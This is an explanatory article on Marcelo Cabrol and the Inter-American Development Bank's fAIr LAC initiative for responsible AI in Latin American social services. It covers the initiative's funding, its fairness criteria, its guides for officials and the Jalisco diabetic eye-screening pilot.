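# Marcelo Cabrol and fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's initiative on responsible AI

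## Marcelo Cabrol and the founding of fAIr LAC

Marcelo Cabrol managed the Social Sector department of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) when the bank founded fAIr LAC in 2019. The initiative promotes responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the social services of Latin America and the Caribbean, such as schools, clinics, welfare programmes and job centres. Its name capitalises the "AI" in "fair" and adds LAC, the usual abbreviation for the region.

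Cabrol's training is in economics and public policy, and his relevance to AI governance comes from the bank's position. An education ministry may want software that predicts which pupils will drop out, and a health ministry may want software that reads eye scans, but many of these ministries have few specialists who can judge such products. Because the IDB lends them money and advises them, the manager of its social department can raise questions about bias, privacy and accountability before a ministry buys anything. The bank can also set terms for its own money, but it cannot legislate, and a ministry can buy software without the bank's involvement.

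### The bank, its instruments and the OECD principles

The IDB, founded in 1959, provides long-term finance, policy advice and technical assistance to countries in the region. AS/COA's *Marcelo Cabrol*, a speaker biography from those years, describes his department as employing specialists in education, health, social protection, labour markets, gender and inclusion. The department and IDB Lab both contributed to fAIr LAC. IDB Lab, a separate part of the group, backs young companies and new technologies, and the IDB Group calls it its innovation and venture capital arm.

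The bank started the initiative through technical cooperation, its term for projects that pay for advice, studies or trials. It usually funds these projects with grants, and the sums are small compared with its loans. On 5 September 2019, the IDB approved an early project with the Mexican state of Jalisco. According to the IDB's *Efficient Social Services for Vulnerable Populations in Jalisco through Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the bank contributed a grant of US$1.45 million and local partners matched it, for a total of US$2.9 million.

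fAIr LAC deals mostly with decision-support systems: software whose predictions or recommendations inform an official's decision about a person, or replace it. In the initiative's founding document, the technical note *fAIr LAC* of January 2020, Cabrol, González and colleagues drew the boundary wide. They included any system that produces information for decisions in social services, whether an official treats the output as a recommendation or the software itself sets an action in motion. A model that flags a pupil as likely to leave school therefore counts even if a teacher makes the final call. A ministry could not escape scrutiny under this definition by calling its software advisory. The authors did plan to concentrate on machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer has written out.

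For its ethics the initiative borrowed. In May 2019 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI, and six non-members joined them. The G20 followed in June. The principles do not bind anyone in law. In the technical note they run roughly as follows:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by extending human abilities, including minorities and reducing inequality.
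- Human-centred values and fairness: those who build and run a system should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout its life, and put safeguards in place to protect them.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and understand its result. Anyone whom the result harms should be able to contest it, with plain information about the factors and logic behind it.
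- Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Its makers should keep a trail of the data, processes and decisions behind it, and manage risk at every stage.
- Accountability: each party answers for the proper working of the system and for the other four principles, according to its role.

If a family loses a cash benefit because a model has scored it as ineligible, the third principle gives the family a claim to an explanation and a way to object. It doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be, who hears the objection or how quickly, so a ministry has to decide all of this before it switches the system on. Cabrol and colleagues noted that Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru had signed up to the principles but had barely begun to apply them, so they chose to work on the difficulties of application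 instead of drafting another code. *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that much of the AI field rested on vague or undefined ethical principles, and that the OECD's text offered a fixed point from which to identify problems. The principles were so new that the OECD had not yet published a Spanish translation, and the IDB had to make its own for the note.

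### Cabrol's career

Cabrol studied economics and political science at the Universidad del Salvador in Buenos Aires and took a master's degree in public policy at Georgetown University. He also pursued a doctorate in government and public policy at Georgetown, but his IDB staff biography, *Marcelo Cabrol*, lists it as "ABD" (all but dissertation), meaning he had not completed it.

At the bank he ran the education division, then the office of external relations, then the Social Sector department. He later became chief of IDB Lab's Scalability, Knowledge and Impact division. The IDB's biography lists these posts without dates. The Org's *Marcelo Cabrol*, a profile on a website of organisation charts, puts his managerial posts at the bank between January 2006 and October 2021 and his move to IDB Lab in October 2021. He must have joined the bank some years before 2006, since AS/COA already credited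 him with more than twenty years there while he was running the Social Sector. None of these biographies gives the year he took over that department.

The Org also credits him with a doubling of the bank's education portfolio, a new communication strategy across 26 countries and record approvals of social funding. These claims come from a career profile, not an evaluation. His time in external relations may still have helped prepare him for fAIr LAC, which depended on bringing companies, universities and governments into one alliance.

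Cabrol probably no longer heads the IDB Lab division in late 2026. He was active in the IDB Group's AI work at the start of 2025, when its *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group* (2025) listed him in the team behind it, led by Fernando Vargas and Arturo Muente Kunigami. The World Economic Forum's undated author page, *Marcelo Cabrol*, still shows his IDB Lab title, but it is weak evidence because the text below the title dates from his Social Sector years. The acknowledgements in the IDB Group's *2026 Impact Report* (July 2026) credit three units, including IDB Lab's Scalability, Knowledge and Impact, and name Francesca Castellani, Oscar Mitnik, Alessandro Maffioli and Yuri Soares as their leaders, but not Cabrol. Soares probably leads the IDB Lab unit now, since each comes last in its list, though the acknowledgements do not explicitly match people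 to units.

### From a half-million-dollar grant to a public launch

The technical cooperation grant that founded fAIr LAC has a board date of 24 April 2019, about a month before the OECD adopted its AI principles. It was worth US$0.53 million, according to *Fair LAC*, the project's entry in the Early Warning System, a public database that reproduces development banks' project disclosures. The grant was meant to give the IDB itself, "starting with the Department of the Social Sector", the analytic and practical skills to support ethical and widespread use of AI in social services. The entry lists the recipient as the bank's borrowing countries in general, without naming a ministry, and the grant was too small to build systems across the region.

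The grant was meant both to spread AI and to restrain it, though the two aims did not always carry equal weight. The project's full title referred to "efficient and individualized" social services. The English title of the 2020 technical note referred to "responsible and widespread adoption", while the Spanish title described adoption as "ethical and responsible" and omitted "widespread". A government could reasonably take the English title as encouragement to buy more AI and the Spanish title as advice to be careful with it.

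The September grant for Jalisco was far larger than the founding one, with nearly three times as much money from the bank alone. It came from the Multilateral Investment Fund, which IDB Lab administers, so the Social Sector was not the only funder of the early work. The IDB placed the Jalisco project in its lowest category of environmental and social risk. That category covers environmental harm and the social harm that accompanies it, so it does not show whether an algorithm treats patients or families fairly.

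By 21 October 2019 the bank had filed a document titled "fAIr LAC Who We Are" among the Jalisco papers. IDB Lab's *Ethical artificial intelligence starting point and not aspiration* dates the initiative to late 2019, which fits a public launch around then, several months after the first approval of funds. Dutra-Borges de Almeida's *Telefónica joins the fAIr LAC initiative*, an account from one of the corporate partners, includes a photograph of Luis Alberto Moreno, then president of the IDB, with the partners' representatives. Cabrol does not appear in the account.

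The main partner was C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on technology and public policy. The IDB writes that it designed the initiative in collaboration with C Minds and with advice from experts in the region. Dutra-Borges de Almeida also lists Microsoft, Google, Telefónica and IDRC, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries. Local partners included AGESIC, Uruguay's digital government agency, as well as Facebook, the consultancy NTT/Everis and the Mexican university Tecnológico de Monterrey. Together they announced a programme of standards, tools, pilots, local centres and public debate. The tools were to include certifications and algorithmic audits (independent examinations of particular AI systems).

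An advisory group of outside experts also supported the initiative. The technical note thanks sixteen members by name, including Constanza Gómez-Mont, the founder of C Minds; Gemma Galdon Clavell, who founded the algorithm-auditing firm Eticas; Joana Varón of the Brazilian digital-rights group Coding Rights; and the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates. The group's task was to advise on the design and execution of the initiative's work, relate global debates to Latin American conditions and help guide governments. Cabrol and colleagues drew up their list of the challenges of AI from working sessions with the group's members and other specialists. The group's role was advisory, and the note gives it no power to veto a project or to publish a finding against the bank's wishes.

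Gómez-Mont's double position shows that the group was not fully separate from the partners either. The overlap is clearer on a later page, fAIr LAC's *Who we are*, which lists Google, Microsoft and Telefónica both as donors and among the experts. One practical argument for including large technology firms is that they know how these systems fail and can pay for work that a small grant cannot cover. But they also sell technology to governments, so they have an interest in how strict any guidance is. The same list of experts includes Coding Rights, so critics of the industry also had a place in the network. It is hard to tell from the list how much influence each side had.

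### Who did what

Cabrol was probably fAIr LAC's sponsor, in a fairly modest sense. The founding grant began with the department he managed, which also issued the technical note, and he is one of the note's four named authors. A department head in that position gives a project a home, staff time and standing inside the bank. fAIr LAC presumably could not have started in the Social Sector against his will, but it is much less clear that the idea was his. The project entry does not identify who proposed the grant, and the accounts of the launch do not explain who chose the partners or settled the division of work with IDB Lab.

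The best available evidence suggests that Cristina Pombo led fAIr LAC day to day. An undated speaker biography, the Big Data Forum's *Cristina Pombo Rivera*, gives her title as principal advisor and head of the digital and data cluster in the Social Sector department. She advised the department's manager and division chiefs on operations and digital strategy, and the biography states that in this role she "spearheads" fAIr LAC. Speakers or their offices usually supply such texts, so the word may overstate her part. It is consistent with her job, though, since she specialised in digital matters and sat in the OECD's network of AI experts, while Cabrol had to run the whole department.

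The Spanish cover of the technical note lists Cabrol first, but the four surnames are in alphabetical order, so his position does not show that he was the lead author. The bank's catalogue entry for the English edition, Pombo, Cabrol and colleagues (2020), lists Natalia González Alarcón third and Roberto Sánchez Ávalos fourth. Since that order is not alphabetical, it may well reflect who did the most, with Pombo in the lead, though this is weak evidence. The same entry gives the issue date as 30 January 2020 and carries the number of the April 2019 grant, which ties the note directly to the initiative's founding grant.

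The roles of González Alarcón and Sánchez Ávalos are harder to determine. Both certainly co-wrote the note, but its chapters are not credited individually, and neither the project entry nor the launch account mentions either of them. They should therefore be treated as co-authors rather than Cabrol's assistants, but particular ideas in the note should not be attributed to them. Besides the advisory group, the four authors thank sixteen more people for support and comments, including Arturo Muente, who five years later would help lead the bank group's own AI framework.

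## The case Cabrol and colleagues made for responsible AI

Cabrol, González and colleagues made the case for fAIr LAC in *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, the Spanish edition of the 2020 technical note. They argued that AI could improve social services in what they called the most unequal region on the planet, but could also make that inequality worse. In their view, ethical principles give officials general guidance but do not settle what to do in a particular project, so the useful work is turning the principles into tests, tools and rules.

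Cabrol and colleagues drew their examples of AI's benefits mainly from health, education and employment. They cited a World Health Organization estimate that medical errors harm about 138 million patients a year and kill 2.6 million of them, and they hoped that better health records would later support software to prevent such errors. AI could also adapt lessons to each pupil's progress and help public job centres match people with vacancies more fairly. *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America* adds that 35% of the 64 million Latin Americans diagnosed with diabetes (about 22 million people) have never seen an ophthalmologist.

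Some of the economic figures are less reliable. Cabrol and colleagues wrote that Latin America would capture only 5.4% of the US$15.7 trillion that the consultancy PwC expected AI to add to the world economy. But the 5.4% is probably the increase in the region's own output, as the figures they gave beside it for China (26%) and North America (14.5%) are for those economies. They also wrote that 167 million people, roughly a quarter of the region's population, were in extreme poverty, which looks more like a count of everyone in poverty. Neither mistake undermines the argument, which depends only on the region being very unequal and trailing in AI.

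Cabrol and colleagues wrote that creating economic value is praiseworthy but spreading wealth is more so. They warned against a society in which mass technology is the solution for the poor and personal attention is a privilege of the rich. Even an accurate and unbiased system could produce that result if well-off patients discuss their eye scans with a doctor while poor patients get a printout. But a diabetic who has never seen a specialist may have no realistic alternative to the software, and for that patient the printout is an improvement. The warning applies most strongly where a government would use AI to replace staff who already do the work. None of the note's remedies addresses it directly. Its fairness criteria compare groups that go through the same system, so they cannot detect when one group avoids it altogether.

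Cabrol and colleagues sorted the challenges of applying the OECD principles into eight groups: digital capacity, policy design, security, data, model development, use, accountability and effects on society.

### Whether to use AI at all

Cabrol and his colleagues argued that an agency should ask whether it needs AI before it asks which system to buy. They called this question "necessity and proportionality", terms familiar from human-rights law, where a measure is necessary if no less intrusive one would achieve the same aim, and proportionate if its benefits justify the harm. The note doesn't formally define either term, but it asks agencies to consider in every case the risk to people's rights, how many people the system could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. Cabrol and his colleagues borrowed the writer Evgeny Morozov's phrase "technological solutionism" for the belief that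 technology can solve social problems without suitable policies. They accepted that AI would be of little use or inappropriate for some problems.

They also warned against designing a project around a technology instead of a social problem. Suppose a ministry has an accurate model that flags 1,000 pupils as likely to leave school. If most of them leave because their families need the income, the list is useless unless the ministry can also offer grants. It may even do harm if teachers give up on the pupils on it.

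Cabrol and Sánchez (2021), two of the note's four authors, turned this point into a procedure in *¿Quién le teme a la inteligencia?*, their book on AI in government. A government identifies a problem, designs a response, decides whom to target, carries out the policy and evaluates it, and any AI model has to fit into that cycle. Their sample objective is to cut school dropout by 10% among Indigenous pupils and those from single-parent families. In their view, the choice of algorithm matters much less than how officials will use the result. They also gave an example in which institutions mattered more than advanced software. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Nigerian teams that usually vaccinated children against polio taught remote villages about the disease and helped with isolation and contact tracing.

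The test of necessity and proportionality is probably the most valuable idea in the note, because a ministry can apply it before spending any money. But the test is incomplete, because Cabrol and colleagues set no level of risk at which an agency must stop and gave nobody the power to refuse a project. For fAIr LAC's own pilots, they planned an assessment by the bank's social-sector specialists and outside experts. In the same note, they also called for more technical skills to speed up AI adoption in the region, so specialists who often answered "no" would have been working against part of the initiative's purpose.

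### Biased data and three definitions of fairness

A model that learns from past decisions can also learn past discrimination. Cabrol and colleagues give the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon tried out in 2015. It learned from ten years of job applications, each marked by whether the company had accepted the candidate. The technology industry had mostly hired men, and the model recommended a larger proportion of men. A welfare model that learns from officials' past approvals could repeat their prejudices in the same way.

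Data can also leave people out. The note cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face-recognition services, whose training images showed mostly lighter-skinned people. The error rate was 0.8% for white men and 34.7% for women with dark skin. Averages easily hide such gaps. If 90% of a system's users face an error rate of 1% and the other 10% face one of 35%, the overall rate is only 4.4%. Latin American agencies have little or no data on many marginalised rural areas. Developers can rebalance a sample before training, as Cabrol and colleagues suggested, but this cannot replace data that was never collected.

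Judging whether a system treats groups fairly requires a definition of fairness. The note describes three criteria in words, and formulas make them easier to compare. Let A be an applicant's group, let Y = 1 mean that the applicant is qualified, and let D = 1 mean that the applicant wins a scholarship. P stands for a proportion, and the vertical bar means "among those with".

- **Demographic parity:** each group wins at the same rate. P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).
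- **Equality of opportunity:** qualified people win at the same rate in each group. P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).
- **Counterfactual fairness:** the result for a given person stays the same if that person's group changes. For each applicant, D(A = a) = D(A = b).

These criteria can conflict. In an invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for scholarships, and the programme gives awards to 80% of the qualified applicants and to nobody else.

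| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Awards | 48 | 24 |
| Award rate among the qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Award rate among all applicants | 48% | 24% |

Equality of opportunity holds, because 48/60 and 24/30 are both 80%. Demographic parity fails, because group a wins twice as often. When only qualified people win, a group's award rate equals the share of its applicants who are qualified multiplied by the award rate among them. If that share differs between the groups, the two criteria cannot both hold unless nobody wins. To give each group 36 of the 72 awards, the programme would have to choose at least six unqualified applicants from group b and turn down 24 qualified ones from group a.

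Equality of opportunity is not necessarily the better choice, because it takes "qualified" as given, and the gap between 60 and 30 may come from worse schools or a biased entrance test. Cabrol and colleagues recognised that ideas of justice vary between cultures, and that a society may choose to favour a disadvantaged group for a time to offset earlier discrimination. They called for open debate about the definition in each application. They did not recommend a criterion for any particular service, and left the details to later publications and pilot studies.

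The scholarship totals do not show whether counterfactual fairness holds, since that depends on what would happen to each individual. The note's short description of this criterion is also easy to satisfy superficially. A programmer could change the recorded gender or race, see the same result, and declare the model fair, although the model might still infer the group from a postcode or school. Researchers usually apply a stricter version that also accounts for how group membership shaped those other facts. Without that step, the criterion comes close to "fairness through unawareness", the approach of leaving the protected attribute out of the model. Cabrol and colleagues criticised it because it gives no way to evaluate the results.

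They also distinguished a system's output from its eventual effect on people. Software that estimates the risk of reoffending might satisfy demographic parity and still, over many decisions, further exclude an already marginalized group. A ministry would therefore have to check the model's scores and also track what happens to people after the decision.

### Who answers for a decision

In one example from Cabrol and colleagues, an algorithm decides the order of treatment in an emergency room and a patient dies waiting. The hospital used the system, an outside company may have built it, and a doctor may have followed it, but the law did not make clear who was responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when the software is rented, because the supplier runs and maintains it while the client sees only the results. Cabrol and colleagues called for rules on liability and money to compensate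 victims, and they asked how people could contest a result, but they did not say who should pay. A patient or family would naturally turn first to the public body, since they have no contract with the supplier.

People also need some understanding of a result to contest it. In the note, interpretability means seeing why a model made a particular prediction and how a different input would change it. Explainability is broader, and means understanding how the model works in human terms. Cabrol and colleagues stated that the two are inversely related, which is hard to reconcile with their definitions because someone who can trace cause and effect in a model should find it easier to explain. They may have meant the more familiar trade-off between a model's accuracy and how easily people can understand it.

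They cautiously suggested using AI only to support human decisions. They drew on a 2019 report from Nesta, a British innovation foundation, which found that some officials ignored the software's results while others combined them with their own, often biased, judgement. Cabrol and Sánchez argued more firmly that people must decide even when a program's predictions are 99% certain, because the program has no moral scale on which to weigh them. This keeps a named person responsible, but it offers much less protection if that person has hundreds of cases to clear and approves whatever the software recommends. The note gives little attention to this danger.

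The other four groups of challenges concern the conditions around a decision:

- **Digital capacity:** social services often keep their records in separate systems that cannot exchange data, and governments lack people who can build or work with AI.
- **Security:** in 2016 a human error left Mexico's electoral roll, with data on about 94 million people, in online storage without a password. Attackers can also make almost invisible changes to an image so that a model misclassifies it.
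- **Model development:** developers sometimes test a model on the data they trained it with, which the authors compared to sitting an exam with the answers in hand. A model can also fit its training data too closely or too loosely, or go out of date as the world changes.
- **Effects on society:** automation changes jobs and the skills they require. A leading product gathers more data from its users, improves, and attracts still more users. The authors proposed open data and shared arrangements for managing it as a counterweight.

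### Self-regulation first

Cabrol and colleagues proposed remedies that range from voluntary to compulsory. With self-regulation, a company uses guides, checklists and an ethical self-assessment to find and reduce its own risks. With standards, independent bodies agree on good practice, and an outside certifier checks whether a company follows it. Laws make the requirements compulsory and set consequences for breaking them. Before legislating, governments could run regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that help them work out suitable rules. Cabrol and colleagues thought work on all of these could proceed in parallel, but they called self-regulation a key initial step and binding rules a long-term strategy.

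They chose this order because industry moves faster than legislatures and the most advanced companies meet new problems first. Voluntary guides are also easy to test and revise, which matters when nobody yet knows what a good rule would look like.

Cabrol and colleagues also raised the main objection themselves, that companies may have incentives that run against the general welfare. In the scholarship example, a supplier could truthfully report that it treats qualified applicants equally and leave out the award rates of 48% and 24%. If the self-assessment were private, neither the ministry nor the applicants would know about the omission. Certification reduces this problem, but Cabrol and colleagues expected it to work partly through competition, and a family applying for a welfare benefit cannot choose another ministry.

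Self-regulation was a sensible way to find out which questions to ask, but a poor safeguard on its own. Even without new laws, the bank had a stronger option, since it could have made its funding conditional on outside review and publication of the results. Cabrol and his colleagues proposed something similar, access to finance as a reward for good practice, but they attached no penalty to bad practice and set no date or trigger for the move to binding rules. In the last chapter of the book, Cabrol and Sánchez headed their discussion of law "para morder se necesitan dientes" ("to bite, you need teeth"), so Cabrol may have grown less patient with voluntary measures by 2021.

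### Cabrol's other writing and his view of advanced AI

Apart from a foreword to fAIr LAC's regional study, few shorter pieces on AI under Cabrol's own name seem to be available online in English or Spanish, and transcripts of his talks are just as scarce. His author page on the IDB's Caribbean blog lists a single post, *Technology is Creating a Human-Centric Economy, and It's Based on Trust*, which has no date. According to the biography below the post, Cabrol took over the Social Sector in August 2017, and the IDB's blog index places the post directly under one about a June 2018 conference. He therefore probably published it between those dates, at least several months before the bank approved fAIr LAC's founding grant.

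In the post, Cabrol argued that machines would take over repetitive and dangerous work and free people for work that depends on empathy and cooperation. He admitted that the change could be a disaster for workers who lose their jobs and find no others, but he expected humanity to gain in the long run. Workers would keep learning throughout their lives and need to prove their skills as they moved between employers and countries. He proposed recording qualifications on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter, so that workers could own their certificates and anyone could check them. He called this a "quick win" for governments and pointed to Malta, which already used such a system.

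The post and the note are both concerned with putting people at the centre, but the note is much more careful. In the post, Cabrol began with a real problem, that skilled migrants often cannot prove their qualifications, and then went straight to one technology. He did not ask whether an ordinary database run by universities and ministries would do the same job, the kind of question that "necessity and proportionality" would later require.

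The 2021 book combines both attitudes. Cabrol and Sánchez opened it with a warning from Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, that governments were using AI mainly to cut costs and were building systems that attack, watch and punish the poorest. They recommended a "lucid scepticism" towards AI and devoted a chapter to surveillance by states and companies. They also proposed an "intelligent digital welfare state" that would predict problems instead of reacting to them. They expected every process of public administration to have decision-support systems within five years. Those five years are roughly over, and the forecast was always unlikely to come true because it covered every process.

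General AI, meaning a system that could apply what it learns from one task to many others, is outside the scope of the 2020 note. Cabrol and colleagues reported that most experts thought it many years away or impossible. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* that the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. The note mentions superintelligence only to define it.

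The book covers the subject more fully in a chapter called "Terminator no existe" ("The Terminator does not exist"). Cabrol and Sánchez doubted that general AI was possible and saw no agreement on when it might arrive. They retold the story of two Facebook chatbots that learned to negotiate with each other in 2017 and began using ungrammatical English. The researchers added a rule that kept the bots to normal grammar, but newspapers reported that they had shut down out-of-control machines. Cabrol and Sánchez thought such stories distracted readers from the real risks, which lay mostly in how people design and use AI.

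Cabrol and colleagues were right about the chatbots, and a biased scholarship model does the same damage whether general AI is near or far. Their reassurance that people are always in charge is less convincing, because some systems start an action themselves and a person may learn of a mistake only afterwards.

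## The twelve-country study, the guides and the pilot projects

The 2020 note left many details to later publications and pilot projects. fAIr LAC started with a survey of AI in the region, then published guides for officials, data teams and start-ups, and supported trials in public services. In one trial, clinics in Jalisco used software to look for diabetic eye disease.

### The regional study and the collection of use cases

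*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues, 2020) describes the regional landscape and briefly profiles twelve countries. The IDB produced the study with C Minds, whose founder, Constanza Gómez Mont, is the lead author. In its summary, the IDB called documenting progress and use cases one of the initiative's first steps. It hoped that AI could help the region respond faster to social and environmental problems and reach the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

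Cabrol argued in his foreword that the bank's ties with ministries put it in a privileged position. Those ties do give the bank access, but they also give it a reason to avoid offending its clients, and access protects patients or pupils only if the bank uses it to ask for something.

A survey of this kind can show that projects exist and what their makers want them to do. To estimate how common AI is in public services, researchers also need a fairly complete list of projects to sample from, and they are least likely to hear of projects that failed without publicity. Such a survey cannot show whether a project helped anyone, because that requires a comparison with similar people whom the project did not reach. C Minds also had a stake in the results, because it had helped design fAIr LAC and promising examples strengthened the case for the initiative.

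fAIr LAC also collects use cases online, with the same headings for each project: the problem, the type of AI, the results, the obstacles, the lessons and even the percentage of women on the development team. The IDB's entry for DART, a Chilean system that reads photographs of the retina, puts that percentage at zero. It credits DART with supporting timely examination reports for more than 200,000 people with diabetes a year, as of June 2021. That figure measures the size of the service, and the entry gives no error rates or number of people whose sight the service saved. One of the lessons it lists is that results in full clinical use can differ significantly from those in the laboratory.

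DART should not count as a fAIr LAC pilot. The start-up behind it, TeleDx, began using AI in 2012, seven years before the initiative existed, and the entry lists Chilean public bodies as participants but not the IDB.

### A public project from idea to monitoring

The bank packaged its guides as "fAIr LAC in a box". In a two-page overview, the IDB (2022) listed an introduction, a handbook for project directors, a handbook for data teams, a guide to algorithmic audits, and two ethical self-assessments, one for the public sector and one for start-ups. Videos, worksheets and checklists accompany them.

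The IDB's handbook for directors, *Responsible use of AI for public policy*, is dated September 2021, a month before Cabrol moved to IDB Lab. The 96-page handbook came from the Social Sector, but the IDB's catalogue does not list Cabrol as an author. The bank published the handbook for data teams with the OECD. The separate checklists described below date from 2022, after Cabrol had left the department.

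Suppose a health ministry wants to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home, so that nurses can visit them first. Under the IDB's *Lista de verificación para el director del proyecto* (2022), a checklist for the project's director, the director starts by defining the problem in terms an outsider can understand. The director also counts the people affected, estimates the cost to the budget, and talks to the staff who deal with the problem now. If other agencies have tried something similar, the director should ask them what went wrong.

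The data team works through a parallel list, the IDB's *Lista de verificación de IA robusta y responsable* (2022). The team has to justify choosing AI over solutions that need no personal data or automated decisions, and to define what officials will do with each result. If the ministry has no nurses to send, the project should stop at this point. The checklist turns these two points, which the 2020 note had raised in general terms, into questions that a team has to answer for its own project.

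In the IDB's *Ficha de diseño y factibilidad de proyecto* (2022), a feasibility worksheet, officials describe how detailed each data source is, how often it is updated, who is in charge of it, how the agency stores it, and whether it contains reliable identifiers that link it to other records. If a ministry kept its hospital discharge records as PDFs without patient numbers, officials would find this out before paying for a model.

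The team must then examine what the model will predict. The ministry cares about poor recovery, but its records show only who came back to hospital. A seriously ill patient who lives six hours away may never return, so the model could learn that remote patients are low-risk. The IDB asks the team to state the outcome it would ideally predict, compare it with the one available in the data and look for systematic bias. The director has to approve the choice.

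The team keeps the test data strictly separate from the training data while building the model. It must also leave out information that will not be available when the system makes a prediction. For example, a billing code that clerks enter two weeks after discharge might make the model look excellent in tests, but it would be useless on the day a patient goes home because nobody would have entered it yet.

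The IDB advises teams to predict probabilities and avoid standard cut-offs such as 0.5. Suppose that a nurse's visit costs US$50 and saves an average of US$500 when the patient would otherwise have returned to hospital. If p is the probability of return, a visit pays for itself when 500p > 50, or p > 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the ministry would not visit a patient with a 30% risk, although the expected saving is US$150, three times the cost. The team also has to explain what each kind of error would mean for the patients.

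The team chooses a fairness measure with experts and decision-makers and calculates how far the predictions depart from it. It may set different cut-offs for different groups to achieve equality of opportunity. Making particular people responsible for choosing the measure partly fills a gap in the 2020 note, but they still get little help deciding which measure suits which service.

Before the system goes live, the director arranges training and a user manual for staff, a way for them to report problems, and a simple procedure for correcting errors that affect the public. The director must also set aside money for maintenance. The team then monitors the results for each group and checks whether new patients still resemble those in the training data.

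Monitoring becomes harder once officials act on the predictions. Suppose the model gives a patient a 40% risk, a nurse visits, and the patient stays well. The visit may have worked, or the patient might have stayed well without it. The IDB therefore suggests that, where possible, agencies handle some cases at random or under the old procedure and compare the outcomes. A ministry with too few nurses for everyone could do this without taking a visit away from anyone who would otherwise have had one.

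Throughout, the team keeps one profile of the data and another of the model. The ministry also needs a way to explain an individual decision to the person it affects. The audit guide helps officials decide whether they need an independent audit and what it should examine. The IDB's *Responsible AI Toolkit* gives programmers an online version of the technical manual with examples in R, a programming language for statistics. Teams using other languages can adapt the examples.

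The guides are detailed enough to catch serious mistakes, but using them requires skills that many agencies lack. One item recommends multiple imputation, which fills gaps in the data several times to show how uncertain the result is. An agency without a statistician might tick the boxes without understanding them, or give the list to the supplier whose work it is supposed to check.

The director who confirms at each stage that the data team has completed its list is also in charge of the project. The checklists contain no score that would stop a project and require no outsider's signature. The IDB presents the parts of the box as guides and recommendations, so the careless agencies that most need them can ignore them unless a government or the bank makes their use a condition of a contract.

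### The self-assessment for start-ups

IDB Lab developed the start-up version, fAIr LAC's first product for entrepreneurs. The IDB's *Ethical Assessment of AI for Actors within the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem* helps founders examine how their product uses AI and data, and look for likely sources of error, bias, discrimination and exclusion. The guide distinguishes three stages of a business and suggests ways to reduce the risks. The public-sector version is a questionnaire that helps an agency spot warning signs in a proposed system.

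An early check makes sense for a small company, since changing a product is cheaper before customers depend on it. But the tool is voluntary and the founders are judging their own work, so it has the weakness that Cabrol and colleagues had recognised in self-regulation generally.

IDB Lab now also offers fAIr Venture, a tool that helps investors consider AI risks when deciding where to invest. It may have more influence, because an investor can refuse to fund a company. However, IDB Lab describes the risks as reputational, regulatory and operational problems in the investor's portfolio, so harm to a poor family is included only if it is likely to harm the company too.

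### The hubs

In December 2019, Cabrol and colleagues listed hubs in Jalisco, Uruguay and Costa Rica, though the public launch in Costa Rica appears to have come later. *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética* (Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro, 2023) listed four hubs, in Jalisco, Montevideo, San José and Bogotá. Each hub was meant to connect local governments, companies and universities, and to produce lessons for the rest of the region.

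The Jalisco hub, in Guadalajara, was a joint project of the IDB, the state government, Tecnológico de Monterrey and C Minds. It ran an accelerator programme that had supported more than 21 start-ups by the time Tejerina and colleagues finished their study. It also set up a "Living Lab" to test whether AI suited particular social problems, including school dropout, gender violence and late treatment of disease.

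The bank approved a separate technical cooperation for pilots. According to the Early Warning System's *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects Under fAIr LAC Initiative*, it was meant to teach officials and entrepreneurs about applied AI, find ways to improve social services at scale, and draw lessons that others could apply. Tejerina and colleagues published detailed results for the hub's eye-screening pilot. They mention the work on school dropout and gender violence only as examples, without results.

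### Eye screening in Jalisco

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by poorly controlled diabetes. It can lead to blindness, but doctors can treat it with lasers, injections or surgery if they find it early. It affects up to 32% of people with diabetes in Mexico, but only 6% of diabetic patients get a referral to an ophthalmologist. Primary clinics in the public system have no ophthalmologists.

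The pilot, RETINA-IA, ran in three primary clinics in Guadalajara from August 2021 to March 2022 and screened 1,053 people. An optometrist photographed each patient's retinas, and ophthalmologists from the state's medical college graded the images through a telemedicine platform. Software also analysed the images, but a specialist always had to confirm its result. The clinics sent patients with advanced disease or ungradable photographs to a public hospital.

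Jalisco's government had already trained its own models on public data from other countries, but the clinics tried screening patients with EyeArt instead. EyeArt is a commercial product certified by the US Food and Drug Administration, and it cost 180 pesos (about US$9) per diagnosis. The pilot therefore provides evidence about how an existing product worked in Mexican clinics, but little about AI built in the region.

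Tejerina and colleagues compared EyeArt's referrals with the specialists' grades. Their figures give this table:

| | Should be referred | Should not be referred |
|---|---|---|
| EyeArt referred | 286 | 190 |
| EyeArt did not refer | 20 | 557 |

EyeArt referred 286 of the 306 people who needed referral, a sensitivity of 93.5%. It did not refer 557 of the 747 people who did not need referral, a specificity of 74.6%. Of the 476 people it referred, 190 (40%) did not need referral.

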